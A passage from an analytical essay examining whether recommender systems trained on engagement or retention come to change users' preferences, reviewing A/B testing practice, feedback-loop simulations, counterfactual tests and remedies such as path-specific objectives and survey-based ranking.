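- Launch tests, which typically run for one or two weeks, help a company decide whether to adopt a change. They measure things like clicks, views and quality.
- Holdback tests, which typically run for 6 to 12 months, compare users who have received a team's new features with a group who haven't. They also measure daily active users.

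A holdback test is long enough for users' tastes to change, but it is a crude means of selection because it measures the combined effect of everything the team launched. If more people are active at the end, the team can't tell from the test alone which launch caused the increase.

Companies have good evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users. Several platforms told the workshop that people assigned to chronological feeds spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and that the difference lasted for months or years. On Twitter, a group that kept a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. So in one sense, companies selected engagement ranking *for* its effect on retention. But people also return to a feed that suits the tastes they already have, so this doesn't show that companies selected it for changing preferences. These experiments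 also compared whole ranking systems, which include much besides predicted engagement.

Companies would also like to choose the weights in their ranking formulas to maximise long-term retention. If they succeeded, a formula like X's could favour posts that change people, even though every term in it predicts an immediate action. But Cunningham and colleagues say there is no agreed way to do this. Experiments need to be so large and long that a company can try only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but less trustworthy. If people who reply a lot also come back a lot, that may be because keen users reply more, not because replying made them keen.

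Early and late results can also point in opposite directions. Cunningham and colleagues give these examples:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the comparison group after three months |
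| YouTube started ranking by watch time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

In all three cases, a company that relied on the early numbers would have kept the worse content and lost engagement in the long run. Selecting for retention favoured better content, as counting later clicks did with Google's ads. We can't tell from these figures whether anyone's tastes changed. People may just have learned whether the feed was worth opening.

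Rude or fiercely partisan content seems to be different, because platforms often lose retention when they reduce nudity, abuse or hyper-partisan politics. In the browser experiment, hiding toxic posts also reduced the time people spent on Facebook. An outer loop that rewards retention would therefore tend to keep such posts, whether they change people's preferences or appeal to ones people already have.

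Managers can also override the metrics, and advertisers, regulators and journalists give them reasons to. In 2021, Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher when people were likely to comment on them or share them. A company's outer loop includes these decisions, so it doesn't select purely for engagement or retention.

### What a two-week test can pick up

Suppose a new ranking rule changes people's tastes in a way that will eventually raise engagement by 1%, and half of the change happens in the first thirty days. Over a two-week test, the change in tastes would raise engagement by only 0.15% on average. If engagement varies between people with a standard deviation about equal to its average, a company would need roughly seven million people in each group to detect that gain reliably. A year-long test would need only about 200,000 per group, because most of the change would have happened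 by then.

The biggest platforms have enough users for the shorter test. But a test measures the total effect of a rule, and the immediate part may well be larger. In the YouTube example, demoting tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5% in the first three weeks. An immediate loss of that size would outweigh the 0.15% gain, so the company would probably reject the rule.

However, a company can select for an effect without being able to detect it. Suppose it tests two rules on 100,000 people each and always launches the one with higher engagement. If the rules are identical except that one changes tastes as described, the taste-changing rule will win about 63% of the time. If their immediate effects also differ at random, typically by half a percent, it will still win about 59% of the time. After hundreds of such choices, the company would have adopted noticeably more rules that change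 tastes in profitable ways, even though hardly any of the tests had shown a significant effect. If it launched only clear improvements, it would adopt far fewer of these rules, and the selection would be weaker.

All this depends on many ranking rules raising engagement by changing people's tastes, and there isn't much evidence that they do. In a two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky, announced by Northwestern University (2026), engagement ranking affected what people saw more reliably than what they did. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Neither finding directly concerns what people would choose from a fixed menu, but neither suggests that engineers often find rules that greatly change their users.

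### When users leave

Retention can go up because users are more satisfied, or because the dissatisfied ones have left.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users. Of these, 800 are happy, and 90% of them come back each month. The other 200 are unhappy, and only half of them come back, so the overall retention rate is 82%. If a new feed drives away all the unhappy users at once, the retention rate from then on is 90%, even though nobody's preferences have changed and nobody likes the service any better. A month later, the service has 720 users instead of the 820 it would have had.

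A company can avoid this mistake by counting how many of the people originally assigned to each feed are still active. Averages per active user and the model's accuracy at predicting clicks are more likely to mislead it, because both can improve when less active or less predictable users leave.

An audience that starts out balanced can also become lopsided. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), one group fell to 8.9% of the platform's users and stayed there, even though the initial user base was not biased against them. Comparing this year's users with last year's can't distinguish a shift like this from a change in people's preferences, so researchers have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

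### Retraining that selects for nothing

Repeated retraining can also change users a great deal without an outer loop, as in the earlier example of a model that settled on a more partisan user. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), users develop very strong likes or dislikes of particular items, political or not.

In their simulation, a number *μ* represents a user's interest in an item, and the user clicks on the item with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*μ*)). A click adds a small amount *δ* to *μ*, and seeing the item without clicking subtracts *δ*. On average, each showing therefore changes *μ* by

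*δ*(2*p* − 1)

If *δ* is positive, a user who slightly likes the item clicks on it more than half the time and so comes to like it more, while a user who slightly dislikes it comes to dislike it more. A small difference at the start, or a few chance clicks, can decide whether a user's interest grows or shrinks.

Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which five items out of a hundred to show a user at a time. The "oracle" is given the user's current interests and shows the five items they like most, which makes it a perfect myopic recommender. The "optimal oracle" shows the five items with the highest *δ*, which gain appeal fastest and so bring the most clicks in the long run. Interests became extreme fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle and then two algorithms that had to learn the user's interests by trial and error. Interests became extreme even when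 the recommender picked items at random, though more slowly than under any of the others.

Only the optimal oracle chooses items because of how they change the user. In this simulated world, even random recommendations lead users to develop extreme interests, so finding such interests would not be evidence that a recommender selected for them. We would have to show that interests were changing faster than they would if the recommender showed people their current favourites. Even faster change can occur without such selection, because adding a little noise to the oracle's choices also made interests change faster. The noise sometimes led it to show items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the original favourites.

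The simulation probably exaggerates how far interests would go, because simulated interests never fade. If a fixed share of each interest faded every day, the interest would eventually level off. Jiang and colleagues also found that continually adding new items and exploring at random could slow or stop the process.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, assumed that recommendations never change what people like. They compared recommenders that learned once from simulated users' choices with others that retrained at every step on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. After a single round of training, similar users briefly consumed slightly more of the same items than they would have with ideal recommendations. With repeated retraining, this excess similarity kept growing,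 and users got no more value from what they chose. Someone who saw only the records might conclude that the users' tastes had converged, even though the simulation kept those tastes fixed.

According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of earlier work, some bias corrections work at first but fail after many rounds of training, and researchers test most corrections on only one round.

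*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of choices with monthly retraining, starting from real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The simulations varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. Going from never to always more than doubled the overlap between different Amazon shoppers' purchases under three of the eight recommenders. On Last.fm, it raised the overlap between users by at most about 15%.

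Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each simulated person's choices became less varied over the two years, however often they followed the recommendations and even if they never did. They attribute this to the feedback loop between users and recommender, but the recommender can't have caused it in people who never followed a recommendation. A likelier cause is that, when simulated people choose for themselves, 40% of the options they consider are things they have often chosen before.

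## Tests and remedies that separate the two explanations

In the two-item example, long-horizon training fills the feed with extreme items in both Case A and Case B, although in Case A immediate clicks alone would have been enough to produce that feed. Because the feeds look the same, researchers can tell such cases apart only by changing something and seeing whether the recommender changes in response.

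### Freezing the users

The most direct way to run the counterfactual test is in a simulator. Researchers train one recommender on simulated users whose preferences change in response to what they see, and a second on users who start out identical but whose preferences stay fixed. Everything else is the same, including each user's immediate response to each item. If the second recommender shows less extreme content, the effect on preferences explains the difference, at least in that simulator. If both show the same amount, the effect on preferences doesn't explain the extreme content.

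Comparing what the two recommenders show over a whole run can easily produce a false positive. In Case B, a myopic recommender changes some users by accident and then sends them extreme items more often than frozen users receive them, so the feeds differ even though training gave no credit for changing anybody. Researchers should therefore compare what the two recommenders would show the same new user. They should also train each version several times, since two runs of a neural network with the same settings can produce noticeably different policies.

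Another danger is freezing more than users' preferences. If users also can't remember a channel they enjoyed, or can't get bored and leave, the test removes those effects along with the effect of preference change.

Even a well-run test covers only simulated users. The simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans click more as they become more partisan and Sparr's don't, so the test would probably give different results in the two simulations. A positive result means the training method can select for changing preferences if real people resemble the simulated ones.

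### Changing only the horizon

A company could train two models on the same log of past recommendations. One would credit each recommendation only with the user's immediate response, and the other would also count engagement over the following month. If the second model recommends more extreme content, counting later engagement caused the difference. But that engagement needn't come from changed preferences, because the second model would also credit a post that only lengthened the session.

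A negative result can also mislead, because the log records what people did under the old system. If that system never showed extreme items to people who had come to like them, the log contains few later clicks that long-horizon training could credit to earlier recommendations.

Researchers with a simulator can extend this test by training four models, one for each combination of horizon (short or long) and user preferences (frozen or responsive). If a longer horizon makes the recommender more extreme only when preferences can change, the preference effect explains the difference. If this also happens with frozen preferences, something else, such as longer sessions, is at least partly responsible.

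### Looking for sacrifice

In zdgroff's thread, reallyeli suggested an experiment that gives an algorithm a choice between a polarising item and a more clickable one. If the algorithm recommends the polarising item, it gives up immediate clicks, which the immediate-click explanation can't easily account for. reallyeli didn't know whether the experiment was practical, or whether a natural example of such a polarising item exists.

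Recommenders give up immediate clicks for reasons other than changing users' preferences. They show some items at random to learn how people respond. They avoid showing many similar posts in a row. They may also give replies more weight than clicks, or overestimate how many people will click.

A third item would help to rule these out. Suppose new users click on the mild item 10% of the time and on the polarising item 8% of the time. The researchers add an item on an equally unfamiliar subject that also gets 8% but doesn't change users' preferences. Random exploration and variety rules should lead the recommender to show the two 8% items equally often. If it shows the polarising one far more often, the most likely reason is that item's effect on users' preferences, although the researchers would still need to check that it doesn't just keep people in the app for longer.

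A recommender may have gained from changing its users even if it gave up no immediate clicks to do so. In Case A, the extreme item also gets the most immediate clicks, so recommending it loses none.

### Taking the recommender away

zdgroff proposed an experiment in which people with different recommendation histories all choose from the same set of items. This tests the users rather than the recommender. reallyeli objected that it wouldn't prove anything about the algorithm's "intentions", which is right because, in Case A, a myopic recommender changes its users just as much as a long-horizon one does.

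In a somewhat similar study, announced by Nature Asia, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. This is good evidence that the feed affected people, but not that it changed what they would choose from the same options. To complete zdgroff's test, researchers would have to put both groups on the same feed and give everyone the same accounts to follow, because people may keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced them to.

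A null result could be more useful here than a positive one. If the two groups choose the same things, either there is no preference effect for training to exploit or the effect is too small for the experiment to detect.

Applied to the two-item example, with γ = 0.9 for the long horizon, the tests come out like this:

| | Case A, myopic | Case A, long-horizon | Case B, long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
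| Preference effect's share of the extreme item's lead | 0% | 78% | 123% |
| Does freezing preferences change which item wins? | No | No | Yes |
| Does changing the horizon change which item wins? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the recommender sacrifice immediate clicks? | No | No | Yes |
| Have users changed once the recommender is gone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two versions of Case A look the same if researchers record only the winner, although the preference effect accounts for most of the lead in one version. In a simulator, researchers can tell them apart by measuring the lead. Freezing preferences shrinks it from 0.092 to 0.02 under long-horizon training but leaves it at 0.02 under myopic training.

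### Knowing what people like, or changing what they choose

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, which appeared in an ACM journal in 2024, look at a related problem. When a new recommender gets more clicks, it may have a better grasp of what people like, or it may be leading them to choose things they didn't like to begin with. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues built a simulation framework called Mirror, which works in four stages:

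1. Each simulated user sees every item on its own, before getting any recommendations. The items they are most likely to click on are their initial favourites.
2. Two strategies recommend items to these users. One follows their initial preferences, and the other tries to get as many clicks as possible.
3. Recommenders train on a mixture of the resulting data, then serve the same users.
4. The framework calculates the click rate and the share of clicks that go to initial favourites.

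In simulations with repeated recommendations, it also calculates a preference shift, which compares a user's ranked list of favourites with their initial list. A shift of 0 means the lists are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

In one of the four experiments, people choose how to travel. Their favourite option is fast and expensive, and another is slow and cheap. By the paper's formula, someone who compares only these two picks the fast one 39% of the time and the slow one 35%. Adding a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the slow option reverses their order, with the fast one falling to 24% and the slow one to 33%. Zhu and colleagues trained one model that scores each item separately and another, SetRank, that considers the whole list. When the training data came from a strategy that used decoys, SetRank got more clicks, and fewer of them went to favourites.

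The decoy changes what people choose without changing their preferences as defined here, since a person shown the original two options again would again choose the fast one. Zhu and colleagues count such cases as manipulation because they assume that a user's behavior always reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

The other experiments used imitation web searchers, invented users with interests in ten topics, and imitation players of games made by NetEase. This is how the two data-collecting strategies compared:

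| Users | Strategy | Click rate | Clicks on initial favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web searchers | Initial preferences | 19.6% | 84% | not measured |
| Web searchers | Most clicks | 23.2% | 55% | not measured |
| Ten topics | Initial preferences | 36.3% | 67% | 0.002 |
| Ten topics | Planning ahead | 38.6% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Game players | Initial preferences | 43.8% | nearly 100% | 0.650 |
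| Game players | Reinforcement learning | 55.2% | 57% | 0.774 |

In the search experiment, reordering the same five documents raised the click rate by 18%. Models trained on an even mixture of the two strategies' data gained much less. The best, SetRank, reached 20.3%, about a fifth of the possible improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also combine the loss of clicks on favourites and the gain in clicks overall into a manipulation score, where 1 means no manipulation and higher scores mean more. The score can also rise when a recommender is merely bad at ranking. A model called LambdaFM got fewer clicks than SetRank but scored higher, 1.154 to 1.138, because a smaller share of its clicks went to favourites.

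The ten-topic experiment comes closest to testing for sacrifice. For the first nine rounds, the planning strategy got fewer clicks than the strategy that followed users' initial preferences, but from the tenth round on it got more. Zhu and colleagues attribute this both to the planner changing users' preferences and to it keeping them on the platform for longer. Keeping users longer can raise clicks without any change in preferences, because each user has a limited amount of time, high-quality items use up less of it, and users who run out count as not clicking.

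Suppose a user clicks on 40% of items about their favourite topic but leaves after ten rounds, and clicks on 30% of items about a better-quality topic but stays for twenty. The favourite topic yields four clicks and the other yields six, so a planner would recommend the better topic, despite fewer early clicks, even if the user's tastes never changed. Running the planner again on users with frozen preferences and the same time limits would separate the effect of longer stays from that of changed preferences, but Zhu and colleagues say they aren't trying to explore causes or motives. Preferences shifted by only 0.02, so I suspect longer stays explain most of the gain.

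One of their models complicates the comparison of horizons. It was trained only to predict clicks, yet its results were close to the planner's, with a click rate of 38.3% and 32% of clicks on initial favourites. Half of its training data came from the planner, and its input included the user's earlier clicks in the session. Training on data from a system that plans ahead can apparently give a myopic model some of that system's behaviour. If a company found that its short-horizon and long-horizon models behaved alike, this could be why.

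The games experiment seems to show much larger changes in preference, but 84% of the shift under reinforcement learning also occurred when recommendations followed users' initial preferences. Another problem is that the simulated players are a neural network trained on real players' records to predict future clicks from past ones. If people who click on swords tend to click on more swords, then in the simulation a click on a sword will make the player keener on swords, even though a real player's click may only have revealed an existing taste. Zhu and colleagues conclude that "real users can be manipulated", but a model fitted to such records can't show whether the recommendations changed players' preferences or only revealed them. Any simulator built from logs for the frozen-preference test will have the same problem.

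### Removing the reward for changing people

If Russell is right, companies need to train recommender systems without rewarding them for changing users' preferences. Myopic training ignores all later engagement, so it avoids this reward provided that no outer loop counts that engagement again. But it also removes good reasons to look ahead, since a podcast that someone will enjoy every week gets credit only for the first click.

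Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing only part of the credit. They call something *delicate* if it is hard to specify what state it should be in, and easy for a system to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's preferences could be an example. The recommender still looks ahead, but training evaluates each recommendation as if the user's preferences had developed in some default way:

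Score(*a*) = E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*))]

Here *a* is the recommendation, *d* is a default recommendation, *Z*(*d*) is the preferences the user would have after the default, and *U* is the total engagement that follows. Ordinary long-horizon training would use *Z*(*a*) instead. In a causal diagram, replacing *Z*(*a*) with *Z*(*d*) removes the path from posts to clicks that goes through preferences and keeps the others. If the default leaves preferences unchanged, training selects for *N*(*m*), defined earlier, and no longer for *L*(*m*).

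In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still on it, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

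In Case B, a recommender trained like this would likewise show new users the mild item, because they click on it 10% of the time and on the extreme one 8% of the time. It would show extreme items to users who had already come to like them. In Case A, it would show everyone extreme items from the start, because even with no change in preferences their click rate is 12%, compared with 10% for mild items.

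Engineers have to choose a default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options: simulating how preferences would develop under a trusted policy, applying a rule for how preferences normally drift, or freezing preferences. They tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, changing only the score the outer loop used to choose which learners to copy. Averaged over 100 runs, users' interests drifted less than before, while the recommenders were about as accurate and users' loyalty changed at about the same rate. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. The experiment is also a version of the frozen-preference test, and it suggests that the outer loop had been selecting partly for changes in interests.

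Much drift remained because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless. The method wouldn't help if the content that most interests a user would also radicalise them, as the immediate-click explanation implies. Carroll and colleagues' penalty on departures from "safe shifts" could still help in that case, because it discourages the change itself.

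A company would also struggle to calculate the score for real people. The score depends on how someone would respond after seeing one post if they had the preferences they would have had after seeing another. Nobody can be in both situations, and Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify such effects more than one step ahead without further assumptions.

The usual substitute is a model of the user's original preferences, but the company would have to train it on clicks by people whom earlier recommendations had influenced. In Case B, a model that can't identify the changed users could overestimate how often people originally clicked on extreme items. A recommender with a sound path-specific objective would then show those items to everybody.

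One way around this is to learn only from the first post each user sees. If each user sees 10,000 posts, this would discard 99.99% of the data. Even then, new users may have spent years on other services.

### Ranking on something other than engagement

If reallyeli is right, taking away the credit for later clicks will leave the feed much as it was, and companies need to change what they count immediately. They already do this to some extent. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, describe several alternatives:

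- **Surveys about items.** Platforms ask some users whether they want to see more posts like this one, or whether a video was informative or misleading. They train a model to predict the answers, just as they predict clicks, and use the predictions in ranking.
- **Paid raters.** Google gives its raters a guide of about 200 pages on judging the quality of search results.
- **Approval from different groups.** An article that both Republicans and Democrats like ranks above one that only one side likes.
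- **Quick negative feedback.** Facebook and Instagram put a small X on each post, which people use far more than most controls. Only 1% or 2% of users touch those.

Platforms can also remove some engagement signals, as Facebook did for political posts. Two other platforms told Stray and Iyer's workshop that they do the same.

A survey could help in Case A. Suppose 60% of people who click on the mild item say they want more like it, compared with 40% for the extreme item. If the recommender ranks items by the chance that someone both clicks and wants more, the mild item scores 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 and the extreme one 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.048. The mild item now ranks higher, and no one has to measure preferences over time.

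*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studies how far young adults' engagement departs from what they say they prefer. Using surveys to close that gap could have side effects, since Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences may reinforce echo chambers.

Field trials of less divisive ranking have had small effects on how people feel about their political opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X, with 1,256 participants, that used a language model to find hostile partisan posts and move them within the feed. According to Stray and colleagues, this reduced polarisation by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party.

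In their own six-month experiment, the five prosocial feeds together reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. In recent decades, the gap has grown by that much roughly every two and a half years, on average. But participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms, and the feeds had no clear effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

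Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, partly because creators would respond. A browser extension can't change the platform's incentives for creators. Iyer recalls publishers telling Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of, which supports the expectation that creators would respond.

These trials rearranged posts the platforms had already selected. They didn't train a recommender to maximise approval over several months, so we can't tell from them what such a recommender would learn to do. It could learn to change users' preferences so that they approve more often. In the survey example, suppose a user who has come to like extreme items clicks on 20% of them and says they want more after 70% of those clicks. An extreme item now scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. With γ = 0.9, always showing extreme items averages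 0.1 × 0.048 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.131, compared with 0.06 for mild ones. Long-horizon training therefore favours the extreme item again, and the company's surveys would record that users are happier than before.

Some signals are harder for a recommender to influence by changing its users. A paid rater's opinion of an article doesn't depend on what the recommender has done to the reader. A recommender rewarded for approval from both parties would have to change both Republicans and Democrats to gain approval this way. But a feed that ranks on paid ratings alone would ignore what each user enjoys, and once a company adds predicted clicks back in and trains on them over months, it restores the reward for changing the people who click.
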